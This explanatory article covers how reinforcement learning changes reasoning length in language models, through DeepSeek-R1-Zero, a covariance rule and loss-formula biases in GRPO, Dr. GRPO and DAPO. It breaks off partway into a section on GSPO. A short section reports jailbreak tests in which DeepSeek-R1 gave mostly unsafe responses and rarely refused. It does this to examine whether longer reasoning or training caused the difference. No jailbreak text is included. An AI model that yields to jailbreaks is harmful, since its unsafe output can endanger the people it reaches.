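# Reasoning length as a product of reinforcement learning

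## Training, length and behaviour: the background

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. The working may take a few lines or tens of thousands of words. Longer working costs more and takes more time, but it often accompanies better answers on hard problems in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 series made the approach widely known in 2024. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) credited o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the working when the model is in use.

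Developers usually produce reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. As they spend more computation on this training (RL compute), the model's reasoning often gets longer, and its behaviour changes in other ways, including how readily it refuses dangerous requests. So when a model that reasons longer also behaves differently, the longer reasoning may have caused the difference, or the training may have caused both.

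### Tokens, policies and rollouts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The chain of thought is the text the model writes to work through a task before its final answer, and reasoning length is the number of tokens in that text.

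The policy is the trained model seen as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the policy $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it.

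Take a small problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and both counts include the 6 multiples of 15, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A model that gets this prompt four times may well write four different responses, because every token is a random draw. A complete response that the policy produces during training is called a rollout. Suppose the four rollouts look like this:

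| Rollout | Chain of thought | Reasoning length | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 33 and 20, stops | 40 tokens | 53 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | Adds 33 and 20, subtracts 6 | 120 tokens | 47 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | Reaches 53, checks it, finds the overlap, corrects it | 300 tokens | 47 | 1 | +0.5 |
| D | Subtracts 7 by mistake | 60 tokens | 46 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward here is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage is a rollout's reward minus a baseline, in this case the average of the four rewards, 0.5. If only rollout B had been correct, the average would have been 0.25 and B's advantage 0.75, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

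### One step of outcome-based training

Outcome-based RL rewards only the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write this as a reward of zero at every token except the last, which gets the whole reward $r(x,y)$. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, every token in the response receives credit for the same total. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish the useful parts of the chain of thought from the detours. In rollout C, the early slip to 53 gets the same credit as the later correction.

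In each training step, the current policy generates several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, and a checker scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The next step starts with the adjusted policy, which will generate somewhat different rollouts. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek used, takes its baseline from a group of rollouts for the same prompt, as in the table, and also divides the difference between each reward and the baseline by the spread of the group's rewards.

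This step can change reasoning length even though no part of the procedure refers to length. Suppose for simplicity that the policy could write only the four responses above, at first with equal probability, so that its average reasoning length is 130 tokens. If training raises the probabilities of B and C to 40% each and lowers those of A and D to 10% each, the average rises to 178 tokens. If the two shortest responses had been the correct ones, the same shift in probability toward correct responses would have cut the average to 82 tokens.

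### Where the length comes from

In ordinary use, a chain of thought continues until the software samples the marker that closes it, so nobody sets its length. At each position, the policy gives that marker some probability. If the probability were always 1 in 1,000, the average chain of thought would be about 1,000 tokens long, and halving the probability would double the average length. In a real model, the probability depends on the prompt and everything written so far. It rises after a line that reads like a conclusion and falls after one that raises a new doubt. Training that changes these probabilities changes the length, whether or not anyone intended it.

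Reasoning length also depends on the prompt, even when the model's weights stay the same. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers report that the finished R1 model averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on 2024 mathematics contests, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. When asked for 1 + 1, it tended to use fewer than 100.

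Prompting does not always override a model's trained tendency to reason at length. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, survey studies in which models trained by RL often reasoned at length even when instructed to answer directly. Models that had learned long reasoning by imitating written examples (supervised fine-tuning) consistently followed the same kind of instruction. The way a model learned to reason at length seems to affect how easily a prompt can stop it from doing so.

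A cut-off is a limit outside the model that stops generation when the text reaches a certain number of tokens. Applying one to a finished model shortens the text without changing the policy, and the answer may be missing. During training, the limit also affects the reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a rollout that hits the limit can earn zero even when its reasoning was valid up to that point, and the next update then makes such rollouts less likely. Lengths in training can still settle well below the limit. In the survey's examples, Light-R1 converged to about 9,000 tokens under a cap of 24,000, and DAPO converged to around 5,000 under a cap of 16,000. In those runs, the policy still learned its typical length, and the cap was one of the influences on it.

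### The case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of reasoning length rising under RL is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described again in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text, without first training it on worked examples. This makes it a fairly clean example of RL's effect on length. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, Nathan Lambert pointed out that a model that has already been through ordinary chat training has to unlearn its usual response length, and he suspected that length would grow more readily from a base model.

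Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the run in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required markers. They prompted the model to reason before answering, and deliberately gave no advice on how to reason or for how long. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The company reported that the run used 101,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips.

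Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The January paper gave the final figure as 71.0%.) These figures are averages over single attempts. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The average response on the training questions also grew steadily longer, in a range that Guo and colleagues describe as hundreds to thousands of tokens. Each further step also added RL compute, so length, accuracy and compute all rose together.

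Guo and colleagues interpret the growth as the model's own development, "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". They argue that the extra thinking time helped the model develop better habits, such as checking its work and trying other approaches, which raised its accuracy. In one passage, which they call an "aha moment", an intermediate version of the model writes "Wait, wait" partway through its algebra and starts again. They also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Raw counts increase with the amount of text, however, so some of that rise may only reflect longer responses.

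The phrase about external modifications also doesn't quite fit the training record. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they report that both length and performance jumped as a result. The reward stayed the same and no one told the model to use the extra room, but the researchers had raised a limit that was holding back the longest rollouts. "Intrinsic" describes the steady climb before that step much better than it describes the jump.

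Later work has cast further doubt on this interpretation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found "aha" passages in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL, and traced part of the lengthening in R1-Zero-like runs to a bias in GRPO's formula. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the same type of run on a trillion-parameter model, found that responses kept growing even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on its first rollout. Difficulty does not easily explain that growth. In the same run, raising the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward.

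Response length does not always increase during RL. In the experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, grew shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a plain GRPO run in which responses shrank almost to nothing as the policy settled on terse answers with no reasoning before them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by contrast, reproduced the increase on a small scale. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations, while its score more than tripled. According to the same study, a model in an unstable run may repeat itself until it hits the length limit, which looks like growth on a chart of average length.

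The R1-Zero curve is good evidence that RL can greatly lengthen reasoning even when the reward has no length term. It is much weaker evidence that the longer reasoning caused the gain in accuracy, because the weights were also changing at every step, and a policy that has become better at mathematics might score higher at any given length.

### The same problem in safety research

This difficulty also arises in research on the safety of reasoning models, often in a worse form. Suppose a developer releases a model, trains it further, and finds that the new version reasons for longer and refuses fewer dangerous requests. A chart of refusals against reasoning length will slope downwards whether the longer reasoning reduced refusals or the training separately caused both changes.

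DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, but V3 is a conventional chat model and R1 reasons at length. In a test reported in the supplement, researchers put unsafe questions to both models, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. A language model acting as judge marked 17.6% of V3's responses to the plain questions as unsafe, and 25.2% of R1's. Under jailbreaks, it marked 36.4% of V3's responses as unsafe and 85.9% of R1's. V3 refused 8.9% of the jailbreak prompts, and R1 refused 1.9%.

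R1's results don't establish that long reasoning makes a model easier to jailbreak, because R1 had also been through its own sequence of fine-tuning and RL, with its own data and reward models, and any of these could have changed how it handles a dangerous request. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons at length, refused 79.8% of the jailbreak prompts in the same test, but that figure includes the effect of whatever filters OpenAI places around the model. Such filters can greatly change the refusal rate. DeepSeek's own filter raised R1's rate from 1.9% to 87.3% with no change to the policy.

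Leaving filters aside, training changes the model's policy, which determines both how long the model reasons and how it behaves. Length may also affect behaviour directly, because the model draws each token of its final answer conditional on the chain of thought before it, so a longer chain gives the answer more text to depend on. Comparing V3 with R1 doesn't separate this effect from the other effects of training. If length is what matters, shortening R1's reasoning without changing its weights should bring its unsafe responses back down towards V3's level, whereas if the training matters instead, R1 should stay about as unsafe as before.

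## When rewarding correct answers makes reasoning longer

As the divisibility example showed, making correct responses more likely also raises the average length if longer attempts at a problem are right more often than shorter ones. This rule is exact in an idealised version of training. It is puzzling, though, because reasoning models' correct responses are usually shorter than their wrong ones.

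### The covariance rule

Suppose that a policy gives response $i$ to a certain prompt with probability $p_i$, and that this response is $\ell_i$ tokens long and earns a reward $r_i$. The average reward is $\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$, and the advantage of the response is $r_i - \bar r$. The idealisation is that each probability grows in proportion to its advantage:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

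where $t$ measures the amount of training. These changes add up to zero, so the probabilities still sum to 1. The average length $\bar\ell = \sum_i p_i \ell_i$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar\ell}{dt} = \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)\,\ell_i = \mathbb{E}[r\ell] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \ell).$$

This is the covariance of reward and length within the prompt. It is positive if longer responses tend to earn more than shorter ones, and negative if they tend to earn less. When the reward is 1 or 0 and the policy is right with probability $a$, the covariance equals

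$$a(1-a)\,(\bar\ell_{\text{correct}} - \bar\ell_{\text{wrong}}),$$

so length rises exactly when the correct responses to a prompt are longer, on average, than the wrong ones. In the four rollouts on the divisibility problem, the correct ones averaged 210 tokens and the wrong ones 50, which gives a covariance of +40.

Suppose a policy has two strategies for a problem. It uses a 200-token strategy in 90% of attempts and is right in 30% of those. It uses a 2,000-token strategy in the other 10% and is right in 60% of those. The average reward is 0.33 and the average length is 380 tokens. The average of reward times length is 0.9 × 0.3 × 200 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 2,000 = 174, so the covariance of reward and length is 174 − 0.33 × 380 = +48.6. Length therefore rises, even though 27 of every 33 correct responses are short, because the long strategy has a larger share of the correct responses (18%) than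 of all responses (10%).

If $q$ is the share of responses that use the long strategy, the covariance in this example is $q(1-q) \times 0.3 \times 1{,}800$. Average length therefore grows slowly while the long strategy is rare, fastest when the two strategies are equally common, and slowly again once nearly all responses use the long one. If the policy never samples the long strategy, average length doesn't start growing.

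Real training differs from this picture. The algorithm samples only a handful of rollouts per prompt, and it adjusts weights that all prompts share, so an update on one problem also changes the responses to others. Some loss formulas also weight tokens by the length of the response, which can favour long or short responses regardless of the reward.

### Training runs that fit the rule

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the two-strategy example in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Their main task was parity, which here meant finding the product of 50 bits, each written as +1 or −1. They first trained small transformers to imitate a mixture of solutions, 25% of which worked through the bits one at a time while the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the long method well but could not learn to produce the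 answer in a single step. After this training, the models wrote long, correct solutions about a quarter of the time and otherwise gave short guesses, which were right half the time.

The researchers then switched to RL. One of their algorithms, STaR, keeps the correct responses and trains the model to imitate them. Long responses were twice as likely to be kept, so each round doubled the odds of a long response, and the share of long responses rose from 25% to 40% to 57%. (Under perfect imitation, the change in average length per round is the covariance divided by the average reward. In the 200- and 2,000-token example, one round would raise the average from 380 tokens to 527.) When the models always chose the most probable next token, their accuracy rose from chance to 100% and their responses grew from 1 token to 50.

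Tsilivis and colleagues proved the doubling for a simplified linear model and saw similar growth in multiplication and in Llama models on school mathematics. The growth failed to occur in 7-digit multiplication when only 10% of the examples were long. The models had not learned the long method before RL began, so RL could not amplify it.

Changing the training questions can make responses shorter instead of longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, with the same algorithm, the responses of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct grew longer when it trained on two question sets together and collapsed in length when it trained on only one of them. The paper suggests that the data determined whether longer or shorter answers were more likely to earn the reward.

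Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) intervened more directly in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*. They worried that RL would teach a model to be brief, because its correct responses were much shorter than its wrong ones. In one experiment they therefore updated the model only on questions whose correct rollouts were longer on average than the wrong ones, which are the prompts with a positive covariance in the rule. Length rose during training, as the rule predicts, but accuracy suffered.

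A different kind of reward can make reasoning shorter. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded a chain of thought by the log probability that the model then gave to a reference answer. Chains of thought became shorter at the start of every such run, which the researchers connect to a negative correlation between length and reward among responses to the same question. They later recovered their length on mathematics problems with checkable answers but stayed very short on long-form answers. Runs on the checkable problems with an ordinary correctness reward had no initial drop in length.

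### Correct responses are usually shorter

Measurements of trained models seem to conflict with the rule that length grows only when correct responses are longer than wrong ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) compared the average lengths of correct and wrong responses for four models on three benchmarks. Two of the models had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output, and the other two were conventional. Correct responses were shorter on average in all twelve comparisons.

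| Model | MATH500, correct | MATH500, wrong | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | MMLU-STEM, correct | MMLU-STEM, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 | 1,577 | 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 | 818 | 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 | 382 | 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 | 383 | 406 |

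These averages pool all the questions in a benchmark, but the rule concerns responses to a single prompt. Pooling can reverse the sign of the length difference. A model might get an easy question right 90% of the time, with correct responses of 550 tokens and wrong ones of 500. It might get a hard question right 10% of the time, with correct responses of 5,500 tokens and wrong ones of 5,000. On each question, the correct responses are 10% longer. Pooled over both, the correct responses average 1,045 tokens and the wrong ones 4,550, because most of the correct ones come from the easy question. The length comparison that worried Chen and colleagues has the same weakness.

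In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from two models, one of which had been through extensive RL. Longer responses were less accurate among responses to the same problem as well as over the whole set, so pooling responses across problems can't explain the whole pattern.

To find out why, they cut wrong responses off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% already made the model much less accurate than starting afresh. This result and a reading of the responses both suggest that a bad early step leads the model into a wrong line of reasoning, which it continues at length and rarely recovers from. The length of these responses is largely a result of the early mistake, so a negative correlation between length and accuracy doesn't show that stopping sooner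 would have produced a right answer.

In another within-question analysis, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length instead of falling steadily as responses got longer. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, took 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models and measured each response's length relative to the correct responses for the same question. On questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average correct length. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, had found similar peaks for many models on ten logic and state-tracking tasks, though they pooled different instances of a task. The models with RL-trained reasoning peaked at greater lengths than ordinary chat models. The best length therefore depends partly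 on the policy, and training may change it.

### Why length can grow all the same

The covariance can change sign during training, which would reconcile the growth with these measurements. In the two-strategy example, suppose that correct long attempts take 1,600 tokens and wrong ones take 2,600, so that the average is still 2,000. When the policy uses the long strategy 10% of the time, its correct responses average 455 tokens, its wrong ones average 343, and the covariance is +24.6. At 90%, the averages are 1,526 and 2,209, and the covariance is −167.4. The sign changes because responses at first differ mainly in whether the model works the problem through, and later, when nearly all of them do, in whether they get stuck.

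On this account, training on correctness should lengthen the responses of a model that starts with short ones and shorten those of a model that starts with long ones. Several runs fit this prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter base model whose responses started at around 500 tokens and grew longer as its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 2% to 37%. When they trained a small model that had already learned long reasoning from R1's output, its accuracy on the same test rose from 29% to 39% while its responses became slightly shorter. He and colleagues report that plain GRPO on Qwen3-4B, which also started with long responses, cut average length from 11,078 tokens to 7,767 while accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. But they capped training responses at 6,144 tokens, which alone would have reduced the length. A direct test would measure the covariance within prompts at successive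 points of a single run in which length grows, whereas Wang's and He's teams each measured models at a single point in their training.

Another common explanation for longer reasoning is that the training problems are hard. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) argues that removing easy questions from the training set drives length up because the model then learns mostly from problems that need long solutions. Keeping moderately easy questions and giving them extra weight held lengths down without a length penalty. But the long solutions that hard problems need can't explain the increase on their own, because each rollout is compared only with others for the same prompt. If every response to a hard problem is long, length gives none of them an advantage. Hard problems could still matter if they are the ones where extra working makes a correct answer more likely. In He's results, however, those were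 problems of middling difficulty, and when every rollout for a prompt fails, the correctness reward provides no signal.

Growth also spreads from one prompt to another. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that responses kept getting longer even on questions where every rollout was correct, so every advantage was zero. The rule, applied to such a prompt alone, predicts no change. Words associated with reasoning became more frequent on both hard and easy problems, though length grew more on the hard ones. The paper's explanation is that training on hard problems makes the model more likely to write these words and, because the weights are shared, it also writes them on easy problems, where each tends to start another stretch of reasoning. *Ring-Zero*'s growth on easy questions fits this explanation too. This spreading explains why length rises where it isn't useful, but something else must start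 the growth.

The context limit mostly favors shorter responses. The rollouts that hit it are the longest and receive no reward, so the limit makes the covariance more negative. Raising the limit, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, removes some of that pressure but can't explain growth that starts far below the limit. The 32-billion-parameter run began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, about sixteen times the length of its early responses. Truncation also exaggerates the gap between correct and wrong lengths in evaluations, because the longest responses count as wrong when they are cut off before giving an answer.

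### Whether the extra text is useful search

DeepSeek's researchers explained the growth in R1-Zero's reasoning as useful search, in which the model checked its work more and tried more alternatives. The parity experiment shows that RL can lengthen responses for this sort of reason, since the long method there did work that the short one could not. In Lee and colleagues' tasks, the best length correlated strongly with the number of sequential steps a problem required (0.80 on average) but only weakly with the number of possible states to track (0.23). That suggests that models use the tokens to carry out steps in order, which is useful but needn't involve checking or backtracking.

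Counting words that suggest checking gives weak evidence of what the reasoning accomplishes. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Responses that contained "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher than those without, while responses that contained "recheck" scored lower, perhaps because the model wrote it when it was unsure. The unhyphenated "reevaluate", which almost never appeared, also went with lower scores, even though it is the same word as "re-evaluate".

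In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play chess, first on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally by RL on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. The chain of thought consisted entirely of moves, so the researchers could rebuild each chain as a tree of positions. In the two runs they examined in detail, RL made the trees broader, with more alternatives at each position, while their maximum depth stayed roughly the same. The model also proposed better moves, including the replies it expected from its opponent. The correct move appeared in the reasoning more often, and the model became more likely to choose the best move it had considered. Lines of more than five moves remained difficult.

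This is good evidence that RL can improve search within a chain of thought. It doesn't show that the additional text caused the improvement, because only the added breadth requires more tokens. In the same runs, the models also got better at proposing moves and choosing among them, which could raise accuracy at the same length.

The incentive to search may also depend on the relative rewards for correct and wrong answers. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), reasoning became longer as the reward for a correct answer fell relative to the reward for a wrong one. The paper describes this as learned risk aversion, in which a smaller reward for a correct answer means the model has to be more confident before it is worth stopping to answer. The reward in those runs also depended directly on length, so they don't isolate the effect of correctness.

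*Logic-RL* also reports that response length and accuracy did not always rise together. In the main run, responses grew almost linearly from 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps, and the trained model's average accuracy on the puzzles was 89%, up from 19% before training. Xie and colleagues then compared two other runs with the same algorithm and starting model. In one, accuracy on held-out puzzles rose substantially while responses became slightly shorter. In the other, responses grew steadily longer, but neither accuracy nor reward improved. The researchers concluded that changes in length are probably a by-product of training rather than the cause of better reasoning.

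Comparing the two runs shows that accuracy and response length can each increase without the other. The comparison can't identify why responses grew in one run and shrank in the other, because the runs differed in their settings and in the difficulty of their puzzles. It also doesn't show that longer reasoning was useless in the main run.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in some settings, length kept growing while accuracy stayed flat. When they deliberately increased length by several methods, accuracy usually fell, partly because more responses hit the context limit before reaching an answer. The exception was a reward for words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", capped at 20 per response, which lengthened responses without a comparable loss of accuracy. Similarly, *Ring-Zero*'s doubled limit nearly doubled length but added little reward. These results are hard to reconcile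 with the idea that length grows only because the additional search improves accuracy, since reward would then have risen with length.

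## How the loss formula changes length

The loss formula that a training algorithm uses to turn rewards into updates can also change reasoning length. The formula combines responses of very different lengths, and the rule for combining them determines how much each token counts. Algorithms differ in this rule, sometimes by a single division, and the choice can change length with little effect on accuracy.

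### The GRPO objective

For a group of $G$ responses to a prompt $x$, where response $y_i$ is $\ell_i$ tokens long and earns a reward $r_i$, GRPO adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to increase

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\ell_i}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_i} m_{i,t}\right], \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\right).$$

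The loss is the negative of this quantity. The advantage $\hat A_i$ includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the divisibility example, the standard deviation was 0.5, so the advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 become +1 and −1.

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to a token, divided by the probability that the sampling policy gave it. It starts at 1 and changes when developers make several updates from one batch of rollouts. The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct response has no further effect once it has become 20% more likely, and a token in a wrong response has no further effect once it has become 20% less likely.

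The factor $1/\ell_i$ averages over the tokens of a response, and $1/G$ averages over the group. The original formula also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, but many reasoning runs omit this penalty.

### Dividing by length

When the ratios are 1, the loss weights each token in response $i$ by $\hat A_i/\ell_i$ (ignoring the $1/G$, which is the same for all responses). If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages each token in the long answer only a tenth as strongly. If a correct answer has an advantage of +1, each token gets +0.01 in the 100-token answer and +0.001 in the 1,000-token answer, so training reinforces each token in the short answer more. Over time, correct answers should get shorter and wrong ones longer.

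These two pressures cancel if correct and wrong responses have the same mix of lengths. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the average length then doesn't change in the idealised training behind the covariance rule. The pressures don't cancel when wrong responses vary more in length than correct ones.

Suppose that half of a policy's responses to a prompt are correct and 500 tokens long, a quarter are wrong and 100 tokens long, and a quarter are wrong and 1,200 tokens long. Wrong responses average 650 tokens, so without dividing by length, the average length would fall. Dividing each response's advantage (+1 if correct, −1 if wrong) by its length gives pushes of +0.002, −0.01 and −0.0008. Their average, weighted by how common each response is, is −0.0017. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a response becomes more likely if its push is above that average. The 1,200-token wrong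 response therefore becomes more likely despite its negative advantage, and the average length rises.

Dividing the loss by response length can also make outputs shorter overall. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model trained to find every object in crowded images, where a longer output lists more objects. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, and dividing by length pushed the model toward reporting fewer objects. Dividing by a constant instead removes this bias.

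### The Dr. GRPO correction

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified the length bias in March 2025 and proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant $L$, such as the maximum response length, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation:

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_i} m_{i,t}\right], \qquad \hat A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

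The justification is that neither of the two original divisions appears in the derived gradient of the expected reward. The researchers also examined five open-source implementations of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm, and found that all five divide by response length even though PPO's formula does not. They suspect a habit carried over from pretraining, where developers pack text into fixed-size blocks and dividing by that size does no harm.

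The researchers compared the two algorithms by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 or 0. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. The correction mainly shortened failed attempts, as the analysis of the bias predicts.

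Fatemi and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They point out that a longer response also has more terms in the sum, so its total loss doesn't shrink with length. That is true, but updates follow the gradient of the loss, and each token's contribution to that gradient does shrink.

They offer another explanation, based on the marker that ends a response. A negative advantage makes the marker less likely at the point where the response stopped, and a positive advantage makes it more likely. Their proof considers one response and holds everything before the marker fixed. It leaves out other responses that reached a similar point and continued, whose advantages also affect whether the model stops there. The net effect depends on whether stopping or continuing tended to lead to higher reward.

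The length bias probably explains only part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also measured responses to 500 mathematics questions from R1-Zero and its base model. Correct responses grew about eightfold, from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and so did wrong ones, from 1,039 to 8,206. The length bias alone should have made correct responses shorter. However, these averages pool all the questions, and R1-Zero solved harder ones than the base model, so they may overstate the growth on any given question.

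### Averaging over all tokens

DAPO, an algorithm from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes the average in a different way. It adds up the terms for every token in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens:

$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\ell_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_i} m_{i,t}\right].$$

For example, a group might contain two responses of 100 tokens and two of 1,000 tokens, with one correct and one wrong at each length. The correct responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table shows the size of the push under each rule, using a constant of 2,000 for Dr. GRPO.

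| Average | Per token, 100-token response | Per token, 1,000-token response | Whole 100-token response | Whole 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By response (GRPO) | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| By a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give equal weight to all tokens in a group. They differ across prompts, because DAPO gives each token less weight when its group contains more text.

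*DAPO* (2025) gives two reasons for the change. Averaging by response makes it harder to learn from good long solutions, and it does too little to discourage long responses full of gibberish or repetition. In the researchers' runs, the second problem led to an "unhealthy increase in entropy and response length", where entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. When they added their techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model, averaging over all tokens raised its AIME 2024 score only from 41% to 42%. They kept it mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

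*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared the same two averages and found that the results depend on the starting model. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging by response made training unstable, and wrong responses became much longer than correct ones. Training was stable with a model that had already learned long reasoning from R1's output. At the start, the base model's responses to a single prompt varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of 1.10 times the mean, compared with 0.45 for the other model. Dividing by length makes the weights more unequal when lengths vary more.

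Another experiment in the same study also suggests that length depends on how strongly training discourages long wrong answers. To keep reasoning brief, Nohara and colleagues used a published method of sampling 16 responses per prompt and training on only the 8 shortest. But responses grew longer than in ordinary DAPO training, especially late in the run. The researchers hypothesize that the filter removed the long wrong answers, so training no longer discouraged them.

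Averaging over all tokens gives a 1,000-token response in the table ten times the total weight of a 100-token one, so if wrong responses are longer than correct ones, the update mostly makes wrong responses less likely. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this weighting a bias too, although it follows from the gradient of the expected reward. One of the paper's concerns is that the weighting makes training less stable.

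They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a slightly higher peak when the loss was averaged over all tokens, while Qwen3-1.7B had higher final accuracy when it was averaged by response (44.8% against 43.6% on one training set, and 46.1% against 43.5% on the other). This fits the weakness of each rule, since the 7B model's responses varied more in length and the 1.7B model had a larger gap in length between correct and wrong responses. Their method averages over tokens separately within the correct and wrong responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, by at most about two points over the next best.

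### Why GSPO can shorten responses

The Qwen team at Alibaba developed GSPO to make RL more stable, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the ratio for a single token is too noisy to correct for differences between the old and new policies. GSPO therefore uses one ratio for the whole response:

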